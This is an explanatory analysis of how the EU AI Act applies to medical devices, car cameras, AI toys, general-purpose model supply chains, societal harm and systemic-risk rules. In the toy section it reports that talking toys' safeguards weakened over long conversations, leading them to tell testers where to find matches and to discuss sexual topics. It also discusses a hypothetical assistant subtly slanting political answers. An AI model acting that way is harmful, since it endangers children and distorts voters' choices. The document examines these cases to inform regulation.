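Medical device makers may still get the same treatment as machinery makers. Medical Device Network reported that on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk regime as part of a wider reform of device law. The Omnibus negotiators kept devices in Section A, but that did not end the separate proposal.

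The proposal is still some way from becoming law, as Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a final version. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

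The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, criticised the committee's vote and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the two changes would reinforce each other. Article 6(1) covers only products that need an outside assessment, so if the reform let makers certify more software themselves, that software would leave the high-risk class.

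Besides changing the maker's duties, moving the skin-lesion program to Section B would end the hospital's AI Act duty to oversee and monitor it. An equality body could also no longer use Article 77 to obtain the maker's bias tests. Whether patients ended up worse off would depend on how many of these duties and powers the EU wrote into device law, and how soon.

### A camera that watches the driver

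Many new cars have a camera that monitors the driver's face. The AI Act treats the camera very differently depending on its purpose.

| What the camera does | Safety component? | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds an alarm when the driver's eyes close | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Slows the car when the driver looks angry | Yes | On a literal reading, nothing directly |
| Chooses music to suit the driver's mood | No | High-risk duties for emotion recognition from December 2027 |
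| Scores delivery drivers' attention to set their bonuses | No | High-risk duties for monitoring workers from December 2027 |
| Scores delivery drivers' moods to set their bonuses | No | Banned since February 2025 |

A drowsiness alarm prevents accidents, so it is a safety component and car law governs it. It wouldn't count as emotion recognition anyway, because recital 18 of the AI Act excludes physical states such as a driver's tiredness. A music feature that reads the driver's emotions is outside Article 2(2), which covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so the rest of the Act applies to it as it would outside a car. If a taxi company used the feature, Article 50 would also require the company to tell its drivers that the system reads their emotions.

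A car camera that detects a driver's anger and takes control of the accelerator to prevent a crash is reading emotions, a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act. But under Article 2(2), "only" the few provisions it names apply to such a system, and these don't include Article 5, Article 50 or the duties for Annex III systems. A carmaker would therefore have more duties under the Act if the camera used the driver's mood to choose songs. A safety function brings in the high-risk duties for a toy but removes them for a car, which gives carmakers a reason to describe a mood reader as a safety feature.

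One could argue that the system is high-risk both as part of a product and as a use listed in Annex III, and that Article 2(2) removes only the duties that come from the product. The Annex III duties would then still apply. So would the bans, since it would be strange for the EU to allow a practice in a lorry that it forbids in an office. The Omnibus settled which assessment procedure applies when a Section A product is also a listed use, but left this question open for Section B. The literal reading of Article 2(2) seems stronger for Article 50 and Annex III. A court might well reject it for the bans, although the ban on reading emotions at work has a safety exception that would probably cover this camera.

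It is also unclear whether Article 2(2) excludes the anger camera yet, because Article 6(1) doesn't apply to products until 2 August 2028. Arguably no camera is high-risk under Article 6(1) before then, so Article 2(2) has nothing to exclude. If so, Articles 5 and 50 cover the anger camera today and will stop covering it in August 2028. A carmaker would answer that the camera is already excluded, because Article 2 has applied since February 2025 and anyone can tell which systems it covers. The EU probably didn't intend either result.

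Car law does protect the driver's privacy to some extent. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars to warn tired or distracted drivers, and it forbids those systems to keep more data than they need or to pass the data to third parties. A delivery company therefore can't use the mandatory alarm's data to score its drivers. It could install a second camera to do so, but that would be a listed use under Annex III of the AI Act, and the company would have to tell the drivers about it under Article 26.

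## General-purpose models inside certified products

The AI in a forklift's brakes usually does one job, but a toymaker or medical software company can build and sell a certified product based on another company's general-purpose model.

The developer of a general-purpose model documents it and, if the model is among the most advanced, assesses whether it poses systemic risks. The product's maker assesses the product, and a notified body may check it. No one is clearly required to assess what would happen if the same model failed at once in hundreds of certified products.

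### What testers heard from AI toys

The US consumer group PIRG bought four talking toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland*, in November 2025. They were Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio, unrelated to the chatbot of that name; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Robot MINI, which couldn't stay online long enough for a full test. PIRG's staff talked to the toys about topics including sex and dangerous household objects, and looked at their parental controls.

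In short conversations, the three working toys mostly deflected unsuitable questions, but their safeguards weakened in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. Miko 3, with its user's age set to five, told testers where to find matches and plastic bags. Kumma explained how to light a match and discussed sexual kinks in detail. The tests show what the toys could say but not how often a child would hear it, because adults asked the questions.

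Kumma ran by default on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. After the report, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its policies. FoloToy withdrew its AI toys for a safety audit and put Kumma back on sale within weeks.

Later tests found similar problems. In December 2025 PIRG reported that Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which the company said used another OpenAI model, also talked about sexual kinks. OpenAI told the news site Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from the company's domain. If Alilo was right about the model, it may have got access through an intermediary, without OpenAI knowing that a toy was involved. In January 2026 the US non-profit Common Sense Media reported that 27% of the responses it got from a group of AI toys were unsuitable for children.

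### How EU law would classify a talking bear

Toys are in Section A of Annex I, so a bear like Kumma could become high-risk in August 2028. The Commission's draft guidelines confirm that consumer products can qualify. So can AI supplied as a remote service, which matters because a talking toy's model usually runs on remote servers.

A dangerous failure is enough to make the bear's chatbot a safety component, even though its maker would say it's there to entertain children. The Commission counts wrong outputs as failures if the danger is more than theoretical, and PIRG's tests make it hard to call the danger theoretical. The maker could still object that the model didn't fail, because its instructions for lighting a match were correct. The same instructions would have been a reasonable answer for an adult.

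The toy must also need an outside assessment. Under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, makers can certify their own toys if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise a notified body has to examine a sample. The existing standards deal with hazards such as small parts, flammable fabric and chemicals. If a harmful conversation counts as a safety risk, the standards don't cover all of the bear's risks, and a notified body has to examine it. If it doesn't count, the maker can certify the bear much as it would an ordinary battery-powered stuffed animal.

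The bear may still be high-risk even if the toymaker can certify it without a notified body, since makers of products with high-risk AI can sometimes do that too. But the toymaker would probably need a notified body if the standards for the AI requirements weren't ready by 2028.

Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 will replace the 2009 Toy Safety Directive in August 2030. It explicitly requires that toys not endanger children's mental health, so makers will find it harder to argue that a toy's conversations are unrelated to its safety. For their first two years, however, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply alongside the 2009 directive.

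If the bear turned out not to be high-risk, the disclosure duty for chatbots and the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities would still apply. The European Parliament's public guide to the Act cites voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour as an example of a banned system. But, as with companion chatbots, the ban doesn't require anyone to test the product before selling it.

### What the developer has to tell the toymaker

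Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build on those models. Under Article 53(1)(b), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

The minimum contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page are fairly basic. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, number of parameters, accepted formats and licence, and the type and origin of its training and testing data. Test results, known failures and notice of updates aren't on the list. The developer must record its evaluation results, but in a separate file for the authorities.

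So a toymaker could receive every item on the list and not learn that the model's safeguards weaken after ten minutes. A developer that knew about the problem couldn't safely provide only those items, because the toymaker would hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations. But the developer may never have looked for the problem. A company that develops a model for office workers and programmers may not have tested hour-long conversations with a five-year-old, and the Act doesn't tell it which risks to test for unless the model is among the most advanced.

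Developers that openly release a model and its weights don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still publish information on its architecture and use. A toymaker that downloads such a model can study it more closely than one that rents a closed model, but it has to do that work itself.

### Agreements between makers and suppliers

Article 25 starts to apply to products in August 2028. Under Article 25(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a manufacturer that sells a product with a high-risk safety component under its own name counts as the provider of that AI. The toymaker therefore takes on the provider's duties even though it didn't develop the model.

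Article 25(4) is supposed to help the provider fully comply with the Act. It requires the provider and any company that supplies part of the system to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The European Union added the words "AI model" to this paragraph in July 2026 and made breaches punishable with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The change followed pressure from Parliament. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that Parliament's officials had provisionally agreed in March to tighten these duties.

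As a last resort, a notified body can ask for access to the trained model. A toymaker that rents its model over the internet doesn't have a copy, so what the notified body can check depends on what the developer has agreed to provide.

Article 25(4) assumes that the two companies know each other. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes longer chains, in which one company develops the model, a second builds a general assistant on it, and a third puts the assistant into a high-risk system. The third company may have no contract with the first, and the two may not know of each other. Alilo's bunny may have been such a case.

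Schnurr suggests that a supplier should have duties only if it has a direct contract with the maker about the high-risk system, so information would pass from company to company along the chain. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their behaviour showed that they knew of the use and accepted it. Limiting duties to direct contracts is practical, since a developer can't sign an agreement with a company it has never heard of. But it would leave the toymaker dependent on whatever information the middle company managed to get, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act contains little about duties further up the chain. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in limiting suppliers' duties.

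Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from its requirement for a written agreement, but not suppliers of open general-purpose models. A developer of such a model may therefore have to sign an agreement with each toymaker that uses it, even if it owes them no documentation under Article 53. It is hard to see how that would work for a model that anyone can download anonymously.

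Article 25(2) deals with a different case, in which a company takes an existing system that isn't high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose. Suppose a software firm turns a general office assistant into a program that diagnoses heart disease. The firm becomes the provider, and the company behind the assistant must cooperate with it. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this includes, where relevant:

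- enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, for example for testing

The minimum list for model developers lacks the second item. But none of the duty applies if the first company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to a company whose customer ignores its terms, since the company never agreed to supply a medical device. It also means that the firm with the least information about its diagnostic program has no right under this paragraph to help from the assistant's provider.

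Article 25(4) has no such exception. Schnurr (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, that a company ruling out high-risk use might therefore escape the duty in Article 25(2) but still owe cooperation under Article 25(4) if its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. A court would have to settle the question.

### Who supervises the model and who supervises the product

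Under Article 75, the AI Office has sole power over systems that a company or its group builds on its own model, except systems related to Annex I products. If OpenAI made its own talking bear, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the bear. The exception makes no difference to a toymaker that uses another company's model, because national authorities supervise its toys anyway.

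The European Union says in recital 31 that national authorities should stay responsible, particularly in sectors that already have specific supervision. This is sensible for most faults, because toy inspectors know how small children treat toys, and the AI Office would otherwise have to learn the law on lifts and pressure equipment.

No authority supervises all the products that use a given model. In each of the 27 EU countries, toy inspectors handle toys and device regulators handle medical software. The same weakness in a model could lead to a parent's complaint to a toy inspector in France and a hospital's incident report to a device regulator in Poland.

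The Act does connect these authorities:

- A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.
- National authorities must notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office, of serious incidents.
- A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules.

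These arrangements help most when someone already suspects the model. If the French complaint and the Polish report don't mention which model the products use, the Commission may see two unrelated faults.

Even if the AI Office traces both faults to one model, it may find that the developer has broken no rule. A model that talks to children about matches can meet all the duties for ordinary general-purpose models, which mainly concern documentation and copyright. The rule on supplier agreements is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so a national toy authority would apparently be responsible for fining a foreign model developer that refused to cooperate.

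### Updates after certification

A European medical device certificate can last up to five years, while model developers often release new versions within months. Under Article 43(4) (European Commission, *Article 43*), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

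The Act makes an explicit exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance. Replacing one model with another isn't learning in that sense, but a provider might still argue that it had foreseen the replacement, since the general definition covers only unplanned changes. Schnurr describes a recruitment tool whose vendor swaps in a newer general-purpose model, considerably changing the tool's accuracy, and concludes that the Act doesn't settle whether this requires a new assessment. The answer depends largely on how broadly the provider defined the system in the first assessment.

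Suppose a toymaker writes in its documentation that its talking bear "may use later versions of the model". The notified body would have to approve answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. It could reasonably insist on limits, such as a fixed set of test conversations that every new version must pass, and treat a version that fails as a substantial modification.

General EU guidance on product law lets makers skip tests on parts that a modification doesn't affect. This saves a lot of work when a company changes a toy bear's battery, but much less when it replaces the language model, since every answer may change.

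The toymaker may not know about the update. Developers have to keep their documentation current and available, but Article 53 doesn't expressly require them to announce a new version. Many let customers stay on a specific version for a time and then retire it, which only postpones the problem. The written agreement under Article 25(4) could require advance notice of updates, which is probably the most useful clause a toymaker could ask for.

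A developer that changed the model without telling anyone might even become responsible for the toy bear. Article 25(1) makes any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, and replacing the model behind a product is arguably a substantial modification. But a court might well hold the toymaker responsible instead, for building its bear on a service that can change without notice.

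An update can also make a product that doesn't use the updated model work less well. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward afterwards. The first program's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy for older people. The change is within the maker's plan for updates, so nobody needs to reassess it. But a given score now indicates a slightly different level of risk, so the second program may give its alarms too late even though its maker has changed nothing.

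### Language models in medical devices

Certified medical products have started to use language models. In 2025 Prof. Valmed, a German program that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, received a European certificate in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. Little public evidence shows how such products perform after certification, so most of what researchers know comes from tests of the underlying models.

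Omar and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. Depending on the model and the instructions, the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. GPT-4o did best, at 53%, and a warning in its instructions reduced that to 23%. All six models made this error, so a device maker couldn't have avoided it by changing supplier. But device makers can add such a warning themselves, so two products with the same model may differ a lot in safety.

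A good result for the model doesn't guarantee a good product. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow correct suggestions. A developer's own tests couldn't have revealed this, which is a good argument for requiring each product's maker to test the product with its users.

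### Two hundred products and one model

Suppose that 200 certified products each have a 1% chance of a serious fault that testing has missed. The expected number of faulty products is 200 × 0.01 = 2, whether the faults are independent or all come from one shared model, because expected values add in both cases. The probability distribution of the number of faulty products, however, is very different in the two cases.

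| | Independent faults | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty products | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no product is faulty | 13.4% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 10 are faulty | Less than 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 are faulty | 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ | 1% |

If faults were independent, authorities would usually find one or more faulty products, withdraw them and perhaps learn from them, but if the products shared a model, authorities would find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100 and the products would look safer than they are.

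A notified body can't tell from testing one product whether its faults are independent of faults in other products. Testing a toy bear can show, at best, that it has a 1% chance of a fault. If a second bear has an independent 1% chance of a fault, the chance that both are faulty is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both would get the same fault from the same model, the chance is 1 in 100. To know which case applies, the notified body needs to know which model the second bear uses.

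The technical documentation for each high-risk system must describe any pre-trained systems that the maker took from other companies, but nobody has to compare these descriptions across products. The public database of high-risk systems doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk only because of their product.

Real products would fall between the two columns. If half of each bear's risk came from its own design and half from the shared model, the expected number of faulty products would still be about two, but the chance that all 200 failed together would be about 0.5%. Using different models wouldn't make the faults fully independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

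Some variety remains, and it can protect people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that models with similar overall accuracy often make mistakes about different people. A patient whom one diagnostic program wrongly reassures might get a correct answer from another, but probably not if both use the same model. The paper argues that the Act already requires providers to report a system's accuracy for specific people as well as overall. But each provider reports only on its own system.

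Shared failures are worse than independent ones when they make each other more harmful. A hospital that loses one diagnostic program can switch to a competitor's, but not if the competitor's program has the same fault. If the harm from each faulty product just adds up, shared and independent failures are equally bad on average. A shared model may also be better than 200 separate ones. If it reduced each product's chance of a fault from 1% to 0.2%, the expected number of faulty products would fall from 2 to 0.4, although there would be a 0.2% chance of losing all 200 at once. Someone has to weigh these two effects, but no single company has the information to do it.

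By the four-part test, laws and authorities cover each toy bear, but no one has a duty to look for the fault the bears share. The developer of a very advanced model comes closest to having that duty, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that can spread along the value chain. However, the risk must also be specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, and giving a child bad advice about matches isn't an advanced capability.

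### Whether the maker's responsibility is enough

The best defence of the current rules is that the product's maker is responsible for the whole product. A toymaker can't excuse a dangerous bear by blaming its supplier, and if it can't get the information it needs to comply, it can't lawfully sell the bear. PIRG's staff found out what Kumma said by talking to it, which a toymaker can also do without the model's weights. If every toymaker did this before selling, 200 separate assessments would give 200 chances to find the shared fault.

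The rules on models and products also apply together, so when a toymaker builds a developer's model into a toy, the developer keeps its duties and the toymaker takes on its own. From 2028, a toymaker whose toy is classed as high-risk will also have to monitor it after the sale and report serious incidents.

This defence works well for faults that a competent test would find. But 200 assessments may be little better than one at catching faults that an update introduces, or faults that all the makers miss for the same reason, such as using a standard test that leaves out long conversations.

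Product law has dealt with shared parts before. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators that could explode and injure people in the car, and 19 carmakers had installed them in vehicles that met the safety rules. US recalls covered about 67 million inflators. Checking each car model separately hadn't prevented the problem, but the carmakers knew which cars contained the inflators and could replace them. A language model is easier to replace because one update can repair every product that uses it, but it is harder to trace if its developer doesn't know which products those are.

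The Act requires the maker of a high-risk product to investigate a serious incident, but Schnurr notes that it doesn't require the same of suppliers. Their duty to help depends on what Article 25(4) covers. Schnurr proposes that suppliers share information about incidents connected to their model, including those in other companies' products. A maker of medical software would then learn that a toy had failed because of a model both products use. Suppliers may resist because incident reports can reveal trade secrets and scare off customers, so Schnurr also suggests a common incident database with safeguards for confidential information, as aviation has.

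Cloud platforms that host models could also help, because they can often see which customers use which model even when the developer can't. CERRE (2025) calls them influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates", although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information.

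## Harms to society that the systemic-risk rules miss

A fault that many products share still harms individual people, such as a child who has learned to light a match or a patient who is diagnosed late. Other harms can build up without any one person having much to complain about.

Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm in *Beyond the individual*. Individual harm happens to an identifiable person, for example when a face recognition system discriminates against a Black man. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, in this case the people of colour the system scans. Societal harm damages an interest everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its members equally, so it also affects people the system never scans.

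### Small effects and a large total

Suppose 10 million people vote in a country, and 4 million of them ask the same AI assistant about the parties. The assistant describes Party A's policies slightly more warmly than Party B's but says nothing false. As a result, one user in 200 switches from B to A.

That makes 4,000,000 ÷ 200 = 20,000 switched votes. Each switch moves a vote from B to A, so the gap between the parties changes by 40,000. If B would have won by 30,000 votes, A now wins by 10,000.

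No single conversation looks harmful. The assistant doesn't change how 99.5% of users vote, and the others change their minds after reading about politics, as voters often do. A small study wouldn't find the effect either. If researchers compared 1,000 users with 1,000 similar non-users, they would expect a difference of five votes, but chance alone often produces a difference of 20. For a reliable test, they would need about 157,000 people in each group.

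The harm is even harder to attribute when it comes from several companies. If the 4 million users were split equally among five assistants with the same slant, each assistant would change the gap by 8,000. Any one company could truthfully say that making its own assistant neutral wouldn't have changed the result, because the other four would still have shifted the gap by 32,000.

Smuha argues that EU law handles societal harm poorly because it relies heavily on individuals to defend their own rights. People may not know that a system has affected them, or may be unable to prove it, and the effect on each person may be too small to justify a lawsuit. People may also consent to a practice because they like the service, although the consequences fall on others too. Societal harm often appears late, after many organisations have adopted the same practice, which makes it hard to establish who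 caused it.

Smuha looks to environmental law for solutions, because pollution from one source may also be fairly harmless while the total is not. Under environmental law, the public can comment on impact assessments, an EU agency monitors the state of the environment, and people can challenge some official decisions in court without showing that they suffered personally. The AI Act contains a small part of this, since Article 85 lets anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act complain to an authority, whether or not the company has harmed them. But a complaint about the slanted assistant would fail unless some rule required the company to look for the slant.

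Societal harm can be hard to measure. Damage to democracy, for example, is harder to quantify than an oil spill. Smuha accepts that this makes standards harder to write, and suggests breaking interests such as democracy into measurable parts, as existing rule-of-law indexes do. An authority that polices political slant must also decide what a neutral answer is, and a government could abuse that power. That risk is a stronger argument against letting authorities correct AI systems' answers than against making companies measure the effect of those answers.

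### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU does have rules for large-scale risk, but the AI Act attaches them to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
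- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Because capabilities are hard to compare, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact ones if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that number in about 12 days.

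The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so, it considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A developer must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a reassessment. The Commission may change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act.

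Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that advanced capabilities shouldn't be enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class, since its safeguards might be nearly perfect. The developer's right to rebut the presumption supports their reading. They also object that the threshold measures the wrong thing, because a small model that many institutions depend on can do more damage than a large one that few people use. The Commission could designate such a model partly because of its reach, but only if it found the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

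If the assistant in the election example runs on a modest model, these rules do not require its developer to check for a slant, however many voters use it.

### Risks "specific to" advanced models

Even the developer of a very advanced model only has to address risks that fit the definition of systemic risk. The hardest part of that definition to interpret is the phrase "specific to". Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read it, which lead to quite different results.

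| What the risk needs to qualify | Large-scale discrimination | False information |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole category exists only in the most advanced models | Left out, because older models discriminate too | Left out, because older models make things up too |
| Its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models | Arguably included, but the evidence is mixed | Doubtful, because advanced models make fewer errors |
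| It comes from abilities the most advanced models have, even if others share them | Included | Included |

The category reading is implausible. Older models can also give some help with cyberattacks, so this reading would exclude one of the risks the legislature most clearly had in mind. The shared-ability reading would include almost anything a text generator can do. Hacker and colleagues would welcome that breadth but concede that it fits the law badly. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, and the Commission assumes in its guidelines that these capabilities go beyond ordinary text generation. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level reading is right. It matches the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm.

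Under the level reading, the harm from false information depends on how often a model makes errors and how often readers act on them. Hacker and colleagues cite error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. GPT-4 may still mislead readers more often if its better writing makes its errors more convincing. If readers acted on 10% of GPT-3.5's errors and 20% of GPT-4's (both figures are invented), the share of answers that misled someone into acting would rise from 4% to 5.8%. Hacker and colleagues accept that this is at best a narrow way to bring false information under the rules, because it depends on how a particular model presents its answers.

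They are more confident about discrimination. Training with feedback has reduced some open bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. Since these findings are mixed, their conclusion depends largely on the claim that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. This weakens their argument, because the Act mentions reach separately, as one way to have an impact on the market, and popularity isn't a capability. A company could accept that its model's bias affects millions of people and still deny that the risk is specific to what the model can do.

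The condition about the EU market may also exclude some harms to society. If it refers only to commerce, biased hiring easily meets it because employers miss good workers, but a changed election result may not. Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of the legal order on which the market depends. The definition's mention of harm to society as a whole supports their reading, but a court could still require a separate effect on the market. Hacker and colleagues recommend dropping the condition.

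Hacker and colleagues also propose separating two questions that the Act combines, namely what a systemic risk is and which companies must assess it. A legislature could still limit the duties to large developers to spare small ones the expense, without denying that smaller models can cause systemic harm.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act leaves much of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

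Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out two routes by which a risk gets onto a company's list. Four risks are always on it:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For all other risks, the company lists candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider known incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant that the AI Office has communicated. It then checks each candidate against the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the Code, a risk is also more likely to count if, for example, it takes effect quickly, is hard to reverse or has very unequal effects. For each risk that qualifies, as for the four fixed ones, the company writes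 scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

So a company that signs must consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic and cite the disputed words "specific to" in support.

Hacker and colleagues call this a fundamental rights gap and report considerable tension over it during the negotiations. One camp wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers to society, while the other wanted equal attention to rights because harms to rights are already happening and affect many vulnerable people. A longer list would also have made companies' costs harder to predict.

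There is a practical case for keeping the list of systemic risks short, because testers can check whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, whereas discrimination often depends on what a customer does with the model. The Act's high-risk rules will also require suppliers of recruitment software to examine their data for bias from December 2027. This argument works for the uses those rules list, but not for ordinary chatbot conversations, where the public uses the model directly and the high-risk rules may not apply.

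Harmful manipulation, the fixed risk most closely related to democracy, does little to cover the slanted assistant. The Code describes it as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. That description fits a government using a model to run a persuasion campaign in another country, but not a slant that nobody intended.

Companies may also follow examples that focus on disasters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. The example presents the framework of an imaginary developer that wants to address potential catastrophic risks, and METR warns that it may not fully follow the Code. A company that copied it could easily give little thought to rights.

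Without any change to the law, the AI Office could publish evidence that bias or false information is worse in the newest models. Signatories must consider what the Office communicates, so companies that left those risks off their lists would find the omission harder to defend.

In July 2026, the European Union left the definition of systemic risk and the duties of model developers unchanged but clarified the Code's legal effect. Hacker and colleagues had written that signatories are presumed to comply with the sections the Code covers. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, codes of practice create no such presumption, although developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a binding act. The Commission now publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Since August 2026, it has also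 been able to fine developers that break the underlying rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A protein model outside the rules

The Code's fixed list includes biological weapons, yet some models that might help to make them may fall outside the rules altogether. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one example, EvolutionaryScale's protein-design model ESM3. A user enters part of a protein's amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger versions are available only through the company's own interface, which filters requests for safety.

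Biologists can use such a model to develop medicines. To assess its dangers, Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. A rough calculation shows why that might matter. If an attacker had a 50% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Raising the chance to 60% for four of the steps would roughly double the overall chance, to 0.5³ × 0.6⁴, or about 1.6%.

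Those percentages are invented, and Qureshi and colleagues measured none of their own. They describe their ratings as subjective and admit that the chain simplifies obstacles such as getting materials and a laboratory. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that current biological tools were unlikely to add much to the real danger. Other researchers disagree, and the question remains unsettled.

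The legal argument is firmer. The Act's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models, so ESM3 has to qualify as one before anyone considers its dangers. The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but doesn't say whether many tasks within biology are enough. Recital 98 helps ESM3 qualify, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a lot of self-supervised training data as general. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it doesn't qualify. Their indicative test is more than 10²³ operations in training and an ability to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video, whereas ESM3 produces proteins. The guidelines also list models of physical systems, such as the weather, as examples that don't count.

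Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the guidelines' figure. This is probably a mistake. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. At that rate, one pass through the 771 billion tokens they report would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The number they state fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If it does belong to that version, the version that anyone can download fails the guidelines' computing test as well as the language test, and the gap is wider than the paper claims.

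Either way, ESM3 is below 10²⁵, so the Commission would have to designate it. Annex XIII gives some support for that, because it mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider. Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing law.
- It could remove the language test from its guidelines, or add a test for models that do many tasks within one field.
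- The legislature could let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose.
- Export controls or new biosecurity laws could cover biological models.

The second is the easiest to defend, because the guidelines aren't binding and the Commission can revise them on its own. Export controls would do less. The EU's list of sensitive exports covers some biotechnology but not the weights of biological models, and adding the weights wouldn't stop someone already inside the EU.

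### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also use a powerful model for months without releasing it. This may still affect outsiders, for instance if the model writes software that millions of people use, or if someone steals the model and uses it to find security flaws.

The AI Act's duties fall on a "provider", meaning someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service. A company that only uses its own model may have done neither with the model. Recital 97 partly addresses this by counting a model as on the market if the company builds it into a product it sells. The duties don't apply if the company uses the model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights aren't affected.

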